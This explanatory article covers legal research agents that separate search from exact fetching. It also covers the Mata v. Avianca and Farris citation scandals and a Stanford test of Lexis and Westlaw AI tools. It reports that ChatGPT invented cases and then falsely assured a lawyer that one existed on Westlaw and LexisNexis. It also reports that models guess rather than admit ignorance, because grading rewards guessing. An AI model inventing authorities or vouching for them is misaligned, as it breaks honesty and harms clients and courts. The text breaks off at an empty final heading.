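# Legal research agents and verifiable sources: separating search from exact retrieval

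## How a legal research agent searches, retrieves and cites

A legal research agent is a language model that answers a legal question over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine over court decisions or a service that returns the text of a statute. Its answers need citations that readers can look up, because courts follow statutes and earlier decisions. Language models often get citations wrong. One remedy is to give the agent a search tool, which finds candidate sources, and a separate fetch tool, which retrieves one source by an exact identifier. The agent may cite only text that it has fetched.

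### The parts of a citation

A legal citation is a compact reference to a source of law. Martin (2013) writes in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* that a citation is meant to identify the document and the relevant part of it, let readers find it in whatever library or database they have, and help them decide whether it is worth looking up. Martin's example is a 1989 US Supreme Court copyright decision for which one commercial database lists eight different publishers' references. Lawyers shorten these to "Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid, 490 U.S. 730 (1989)", and add another page number when they rely on a particular passage.

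| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid | The two sides of the dispute |
| Volume and reporter | 490 U.S. | Volume 490 of *United States Reports*, a series of books ("reporter") that prints Supreme Court decisions |
| First page | 730 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 751 | The exact page on which the claim rests |
| Court | (omitted) | The reporter already shows that this is the Supreme Court |
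| Year | 1989 | When the court decided the case |

Citations to lower court decisions also need the court's name. Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* gives the example "United States v. Legault, 323 F. Supp. 2d 217 (D. Mass. 2004)", where "D. Mass." stands for the federal trial court in Massachusetts.

An agent can retrieve a decision using only the citation "490 U.S. 730", because it is a canonical identifier, a standard name for one legal source. European Union acts have CELEX numbers for the same purpose. The case name is still useful as a check, since there is an error if the name and the citation lead to different decisions.

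### How a model cites a case that does not exist

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes between consistent patterns, such as spelling and matching brackets, and arbitrary facts, such as a pet's birthday. Models master the patterns, but they cannot predict an arbitrary fact that is missing from their training text. The form of a citation (name, volume, reporter, page, year) is as regular as spelling, but the link between a particular name and a particular number is as arbitrary as a birthday. A model can therefore get the form right and the number wrong, as happened to two New York lawyers in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*.

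*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's explanation, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It uses the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from plausible false ones, and proves that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate of that sorting. A simpler bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Many court decisions presumably appear just as rarely, since few people write about them. The bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, and later training can teach it to say "I don't know".

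Often it does not, and the paper attributes this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score. OpenAI's figures show the effect on a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost the same share of right answers.

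How often models invent legal sources depends heavily on the model and on the kind of law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of mid-2024 and rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. One of their examples is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The number is real, but it belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

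In a harder test, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described the legal problem behind a real US opinion and asked 21 models to name, from memory, the cases that the opinion cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The scores were low partly because a good case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it. But in their low-scoring answers, 20 of the 21 models named a specific authority more than 94% of the time instead of admitting that they could not answer.

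Results for statutes are better. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections even when working from memory alone, while some small open models invented about a fifth or more of the sections they cited. Statutes probably do better partly because a country has far fewer of them than court decisions and people quote them far more often. The Thai test also used newer models. The best systems no longer invent citations constantly, at least for statutes, but a user cannot tell from a citation's appearance which kind of system produced it.

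### What retrieval-augmented generation changes

The usual response is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. The model no longer has to recall the law unaided, and it invents less when the search finds the right material.

With RAG, the model can still draw on everything it learned in training, not just the retrieved passages. The passages are added to its input alongside the question, and it writes the answer word by word, including the citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) documents invented references from models that had access to web search. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, De Martim (2026) argues that earlier legal systems invented sources outright, whereas those with RAG tend to cite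 real documents that are out of date or taken out of context. The argument is based on theory and a survey of the literature, and the paper includes no measurements of its own.

### Search and fetch

Search takes a description of what the user wants and returns a ranked list. A keyword search scores documents by the query words they contain. A semantic search converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where q is the query's embedding and d is the passage's. Some passage will always be the closest, so a search can return ten results even when the collection holds nothing relevant.

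Fetch takes an identifier and returns one text, or an explicit failure if the database has nothing under that identifier. It never substitutes the nearest match.

Both tools are already common outside law. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* asks developers to provide both when they connect a data source to ChatGPT's research features. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data sources and tools.) The search tool takes a query and returns an identifier, a title and a web address for each result. The fetch tool takes an identifier and returns the full text. ChatGPT can cite either kind of result if it includes a web address, so an agent can cite a document that it found but never opened.

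The two tools do not by themselves ensure that the agent cites only what it has fetched, so somebody has to enforce that rule. In *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, Dickason (2026) describes the problem from the perspective of LexisNexis, a large seller of legal databases. The company rejects an integration if a model with access to its connector adds citations that the connector did not supply. LexisNexis has its own product to promote and gives no failure rates, but the criterion makes sense only if models sometimes add such citations.

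Writers on these systems often describe fetch as "deterministic", meaning that the same request always gives the same result. For a database of legislation, De Martim (2025) specifies in *Deterministic Legal Agents* that the result is the same if the identifier, the dates and the state of the database are the same. When an editor corrects a scanning error or loads a new amendment, the database state changes and the text may change with it. A reviewer who repeats a fetch six months later therefore needs to know which state the agent used. A deterministic fetch can still return incorrect text, because a database with a faulty copy will return that copy every time.

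A keyword search over a frozen index is also repeatable, so repeatability alone does not distinguish search from exact retrieval. An identifier picks out one document, which the retrieval tool either has or lacks. A query can fit many documents to different degrees, so a search tool ranks them by an estimate of which fits best. De Martim calls keeping this estimation out of retrieval "Probability Isolation".

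### One question through both designs

Suppose a café owner in New York asks: "I paid a freelance illustrator to draw our mascot. We never signed anything. Who owns the copyright?"

Under US law, much depends on whether the illustrator counts as the café's employee. In *Reid*, the 1989 decision above, the Supreme Court told courts to decide that under the ordinary law of agency, weighing factors such as the right to control the work, the method of payment and who supplies the tools. Some courts had previously been more favorable to the paying side. In *Aldon Accessories v. Spiegel*, 738 F.2d 548 (2d Cir. 1984), the federal appeals court for New York had held that close supervision could be enough to make a freelancer an employee for this purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Reid*.

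Suppose the agent's search returns three results, each with a two-sentence snippet. *Aldon* ranks first because its snippet mentions an outside artist and supervision, followed by the appeals court's earlier decision in the *Reid* dispute and then the Supreme Court's opinion.

An agent that cites from snippets might answer that the café owns the mascot if it supervised the drawing closely, and cite *Aldon*. The snippet breaks off mid-sentence, so the model completes the quotation from memory and adds a page number that no snippet contained. It also cites a second case that the search never returned, combining one decision's name with another's number, and this citation looks as sound as the first.

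The second design takes longer:

1. The agent searches, and a program logs the query and the three results.
2. It chooses 490 U.S. 730 and records the choice.
3. It fetches that identifier and receives the whole opinion.
4. It copies out the passage on page 751 about the factors, and a program compares the quotation with the fetched text, character by character.
5. It writes the answer: the illustrator probably owns the copyright, since a freelancer who works with their own tools and for a single fee looks little like an employee. The program rejects any citation without a matching fetch in the log.

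This procedure catches the made-up second case. An invented number returns a failure message, and a real number under the wrong name returns an opinion whose title does not match. The completed quotation fails the comparison in step 4. Ordinary software outside the model runs these checks, so they work however confident the model is. However, a fetch can also fail just because the database is incomplete, and the agent then has to leave out a good source.

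These checks don't catch an agent that chooses the wrong source. It could fetch *Aldon*, quote it accurately and pass every one. A reviewer could at least see from the log that the Supreme Court's opinion was third on the list and that the agent passed over it. If the search had missed *Reid*, the reviewer would see three plausible candidates and nothing to indicate that a case was missing.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 passages in which a US court cites a case and states its holding, the point of law that the case decided. The models had to pick the right holding from five candidates or answer that none applied. In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. All six were inexpensive models with little or no reasoning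 switched on, and stronger ones may do better. The most cautious system, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked a holding in 30% of those passages, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was present.

The second design does not prevent the last kind of error. The agent could fetch *Reid*, quote page 751 correctly, and still conclude that whoever controls the work owns it, although the Court wrote that no single factor decides the matter. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes this type of failure, in which a model has the authoritative text but distorts or overgeneralizes it. Software can compare a quotation with its source, but a person has to check a paraphrase. That check is quicker when the fetched passage is already on the screen.

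### Existence, support and good law

A citation can fail in three separate ways, and a check for one says little about the others.

Does the source exist? Fetch settles this nearly completely, within the limits of the database.

A misgrounded citation points to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it, and such citations can far outnumber invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an automated judge to classify 5,140 citations by 15 models. The judge classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real but wrong provision, and 1.6% as pointing to a provision that does not exist. A test for existence alone would have passed almost all of the errors. Three legal reviewers checked a sample of answers by hand and agreed with the judge's verdict on bad citations in 91% of cases. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving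 AI errors, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The agent must also check whether an authority was good law at the relevant date, meaning that no court had overruled it and no legislature had repealed it. A fetch of *Aldon* returns a complete and accurate opinion, but the opinion dates from 1984, so it can't include what the Supreme Court did in 1989. To find that, lawyers use a citator, an index of later decisions that shows how courts have treated a case. Commercial citators are long established. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a large free database of US court decisions, was still building an open one when it connected the database to AI assistants in 2026, according to O'Diah, in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect*. The wording of a statute can change, so the agent needs the point-in-time version, the text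 as it stood on the date in question, and must include that date in the fetch request.

The right date depends on the question. *Aldon* is the wrong authority for the café owner, who needs current law, but the right one for a historian asking what rule the federal courts in New York applied in 1986.

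## Invented cases in court filings, 2023 to 2026

Two US court opinions describe citation failures in detail. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm after they cited decisions that did not exist. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a lawyer from an appeal after he cited real decisions for statements that were not in them.

### Mata v. Avianca

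Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work for Mata, wanted to respond that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit.

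Schwartz normally practiced in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it gave a general answer in his favor without naming a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

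Schwartz could not practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing and submitted it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked the writing but had not read any of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers tried to read the cases, and on March 15 they told the court that they could not find most of them and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.

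The lawyers did not withdraw the filing. Schwartz later testified that he had looked up one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing, but had assumed ChatGPT got it from somewhere. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation. On April 25 they filed what they presented as the decisions, six of which were excerpts that ChatGPT had made up. They also reported that they could not find *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the invented *Varghese* opinion had cited.

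ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339, a page in the *Federal Reporter*, which prints federal appeals court decisions. That page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court decided, and the docket number belongs to a third case. The invented *Varghese* opinion lists three real judges, but one sits on a different court from the other two. It opens with a claim over one man's death and then describes a different man, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Some of the cases it cites are also invented, and others have the right name and number but do not address the point they are cited for.

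On May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT. He attached screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, which was not an independent check because the same model had invented the case. ChatGPT replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial legal databases.

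On June 22, 2023, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. The finding rested largely on how the lawyers had responded to Avianca's challenge. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth soon after it.

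The filing would have failed even without the invented cases. Castel notes that only one of the real authorities in the filing fully supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part.

### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal case in Kentucky and appealed a sentencing enhancement for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The first had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product CoCounsel, so the judges suspected that software had written at least part of the brief.

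The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe had cited. All three sources are real: the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines and two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, and *United States v. Anthony*, 280 F.3d 694. The judges also looked for the quoted words in other authorities, in case Howe had mixed up his citations, and found nothing similar.

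Howe had also misstated what both decisions held. He wrote that the court in *Washington* had reversed an enhancement like the one Farris was challenging, but the court had upheld that enhancement. The court in *Anthony* did set an enhancement aside, but over a counting question irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The invented quotation from *Anthony* was about a lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but the real defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

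In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to file a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. Howe answered that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he then spent six hours working on it. He accepted that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not properly checked them.

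The opinion does not establish how CoCounsel made these errors. It may have described the two decisions without retrieving them, or retrieved them and described them wrongly. A log of its searches and retrieved texts could have shown which happened, but the court did not ask for one.

The judges held that lawyers must verify both the citations and the legal propositions they submit, "no matter the tools attorneys use". Citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, and neither did using a product from an established legal publisher. On the use of such products, the court cited a test of Lexis and Westlaw research tools by Magesh and colleagues (2025). It also faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work.

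The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal. It sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings, and also to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

| Citation as filed | What the source contains | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | A different case, *J.D. v. Azar* | Look up the number and compare the names |
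| *Anthony*, with a quotation about supervision | The real decision, without those words | Compare the quotation with the text |
| *Washington*, as a decision reversing an enhancement | A decision upholding one | Read the decision |

The main problem in *Mata* was that cited cases did not exist, and a rule that the agent may cite only what it has fetched would have blocked all six invented cases. In *Farris*, the problem was that the cited cases did not support what the brief said about them. A lookup would find every case in the table's last two rows. Software that compares quotations with their sources would have flagged the three false quotations, and might have led Howe to open the decisions. It would have missed the false account of *Washington* if the brief had left out the quotation marks.

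### How common the problem is

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has kept a public list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since April 2025. It contained 1,455 decisions on May 17, 2026. By November 23 it contained 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The list includes decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and in which the court finds or implies that a party relied on material AI had made up. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The list leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that never led to a ruling. It covers the United States best, because court records are easier to obtain there. It gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

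One decision can involve several bad citations, so the two counts differ. Charlotin lists *Mata* as a single entry but records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in it. Fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

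The list also includes cases in which courts did not punish a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed a copy from October 2026, when the list had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000, though some of these sums were legal fees rather than fines.

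Most of the lawyer entries do not identify the AI tool. ChatGPT is the most common among the 117 that do, but Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 that named a product sold to lawyers, so Howe's experience with CoCounsel was not unique. The figures can't show which products are more reliable, because they don't include how many people use each one.

The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as older decisions reach the list. The list grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 recorded for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions probably came from earlier quarters.

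### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

The Princeton drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues gives less reason to expect steady improvement. Fabrication rose from 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Each model had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and the prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI errors.

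The researchers looked up the citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, Free Law Project's free database. They counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or if Westlaw listed a different case under that number.

Even a low fabrication rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation is independently fabricated with probability *r*, a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 20 citations, that is about 22% at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. Fabrications probably cluster in some documents, which would lower the share of affected briefs.

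Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other sources, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o release that cited the most obscure cases. A lawyer is less likely to know such cases, so checking them takes longer.

These percentages do not include errors like those in *Farris*, because a real case with the right name and number counted as correct even if the document misdescribed it. They are also out of date, since OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1. The experiment can't show whether those models explain the fall in court cases during 2026. Lawyers may also have become more careful or switched to tools that look cases up.

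### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who submits a filing to a federal trial court, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also applies to later advocacy, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning it is fake can violate the rule even if the original mistake was innocent.

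In *Mata*, Judge Castel could sanction the lawyers only if he found that they had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The Second Circuit requires this finding when a judge raises the question of sanctions on his own initiative. When the opposing side asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

Lawyers also have duties under professional-conduct rules, and each state has its own version. They must be competent, which includes keeping up with relevant technology, and must supervise the staff who assist them. New York's Rule 3.3, which Castel cites, bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct one they have made. The Sixth Circuit relied on duties of this kind in *Farris* because Rule 11 does not govern appeals.

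In November 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery imposed a sanction in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, because a lawyer's correction had not fixed the errors in his brief. The defendants had told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. He insisted that the authorities were real.

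The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm was testing. He had assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. On November 13 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally, although his clients had already won the fee dispute. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. In *Mata*, by contrast, Castel held the firm jointly responsible.

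A lawyer's honesty after the error comes to light can affect the penalty. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Brinsa reports on a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candor.

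Courts disagree about whether to make lawyers certify separately that they have checked AI output. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide requirement but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

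## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which the Sixth Circuit cited in *Farris*, tested three AI research products on 202 legal questions. The products, made by LexisNexis and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, each searched a legal database before answering. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of the answers were still false or wrongly sourced.

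LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts", though CoCounsel later supplied the false quotations in *Farris*. None of the companies had published evidence for these claims.

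Dahl and colleagues (2024) had already tested general-purpose chatbots on legal questions without giving them a legal database. The chatbots hallucinated between 58% and 82% of the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. Nobody outside the companies had measured how much retrieval lowered that rate in commercial products.

### The questions and the products

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
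|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Law of a particular court or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | What year was *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*, 103 N.Y. 669, decided? |

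The researchers preregistered the questions by depositing them in a public registry on March 22, 2024, before running the test. This kept them from dropping questions that the products answered well. They had already tried one question, about abortion law, and they reworded a few others later. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the commercial products' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

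Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's whole collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research does the same for Westlaw's collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only a library of guides and templates written by the company's lawyers.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the paper, in May 2024, covered the company's smaller Practical Law product instead. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called this comparison unfair. Thomson Reuters replied that Practical Law was not intended for researching cases and statutes. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, which they tested between May 23 and 27, after testing the other products in March and April.

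The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database. The Westlaw product appeared to run on GPT-4 too, so the difference between their results gives a rough idea of how much retrieval helped. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which may have raised its error rate by discouraging it from declining questions.

### How the researchers graded the answers

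The graders first decided whether an answer was correct. Any false statement made it incorrect, even one that did not matter to the question, while a true but partial answer counted as correct. For correct answers they also judged groundedness, which is whether the cited sources support the main claims. The paper illustrates the grades with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

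| Answer | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| The product declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

A hallucinated answer is either incorrect or misgrounded. Relying on an overruled case also counts as misgrounding. The published totals combine these failures, so they do not show how often the citations alone were at fault.

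LexisNexis objected to this definition. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower rate, but he gave no figure. The wider definition is closer to what lawyers need, as the errors in *Farris* show.

Three people did the initial grading, and a fourth regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades. The grades matched on 85.4% of those answers. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement a little over a third of the time. This is good consistency for legal judgments, but the graders disagreed on about one answer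 in seven.

### The results

The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

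Lexis+ AI did best by a wide margin. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, 17%, but mostly because it gave so few complete answers. Its complete answers were about as unreliable as GPT-4's. The fair comparison for the 17% rate is with GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43% of the same questions. Legal Dive instead compared it with an error rate of up to 82% for ChatGPT, a figure from the earlier study, which used different questions.

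Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes, but length explains only part of the gap in error rates. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the rates in the last column would mean that roughly 15% of 100-word passages from Westlaw contained an error, compared with 10% for Lexis+ AI.

Retrieval helped most with obscure facts. GPT-4 hallucinated on 9 of 10 questions about who wrote an opinion, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw hallucinated on none. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, GPT-4 hallucinated on 16, Lexis+ AI on 8 and Westlaw on 5. But on 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the fair use factors, GPT-4 hallucinated on only 1 and Westlaw on 9. Those rules probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so a search had less to add. The groups of questions are small, but the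 results suggest that retrieval can also make an answer worse.

Twenty of the factual questions asked for the author or year of a particular decision, and the examples in the paper include the decision's full citation. Lexis+ AI answered 10 of the 20 accurately, and Westlaw answered one. Nearly all the other answers were incomplete, although the researchers note that both products had access to the documents needed. A tool that fetched decisions by citation could have read the judge's name and the date directly from the record.

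Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had found more errors because they asked types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. The reply does not include the company's test questions or results.

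It also does not say which types of question it means. The false-premise and factual recall questions look the least like ordinary legal research, but Westlaw hallucinated less on those (19%) than on the other 150 (37%). Leaving them out would raise Westlaw's accuracy only from 42% to 45%. The researchers agree that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in daily use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the companies claimed.

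### What caused the errors

The products list the documents they retrieve, but the researchers could not see which passages reached the model, so they had to infer the causes of errors by comparing the documents with the answers. An error could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | Could exact retrieval catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
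| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% | Rarely, since the agent fetches what the search found |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% | Partly, from the court and date in the record |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% | No, but the text is there for a reviewer to read |
| Deference to a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% | Sometimes, if the record contradicts the premise |

When the tools retrieved irrelevant sources, it was often because the wording resembled the question's. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI received a bar exam question about negligence, in which an airline moved to dismiss a suit over a plane crash. It found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

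The products usually handled false premises well. In one exception, Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and offered *Luther v. Locke*, 2010 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 144868, a real decision by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched "Luther" in the judge's name with the plaintiff, William Luther. A program using exact retrieval could have exposed this error by fetching the decision and comparing the judge's name in the record with the one in the answer.

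Overruled authority is harder to catch. In an answer about car searches, Lexis+ AI described a California rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353, in support. The court in *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* Fetching *Lopez* would have returned the full opinion, including the part that contradicted the answer, but the agent would still have had to understand it. Checking *Lopez* in a citator would not have helped, because *Lopez* itself was good law. The citator check has to cover every case that an answer relies on, including those it mentions without a formal citation.

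Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning, as its search had often found useful material. One answer cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received back "any part" of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. The opinion does contain the words "any part", so software that compares quotations with their sources would have passed the answer.

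Another Westlaw answer cited a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to excuse a late filing. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the search found. If the agent had been required to fetch Rule 4007 and copy the supporting passage, it would have found no such passage.

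The paper describes 20 errors by the three products in detail. The cases, statutes and guides named in the answers are all real, and only the bankruptcy answer invents part of one. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples do not show how common each kind of error was. They are at least consistent with the full "nearly zero" claim by Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, who went on to say that made-up case names and statutes were now uncommon.

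Westlaw's product also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that it wrote the answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, had flagged as bad law. The false statement then remained without a source for the reader to check. An agent that is allowed to cite only text it has fetched could fail in the same way unless a second rule requires a source for every legal claim.

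### Why a working link does not show support

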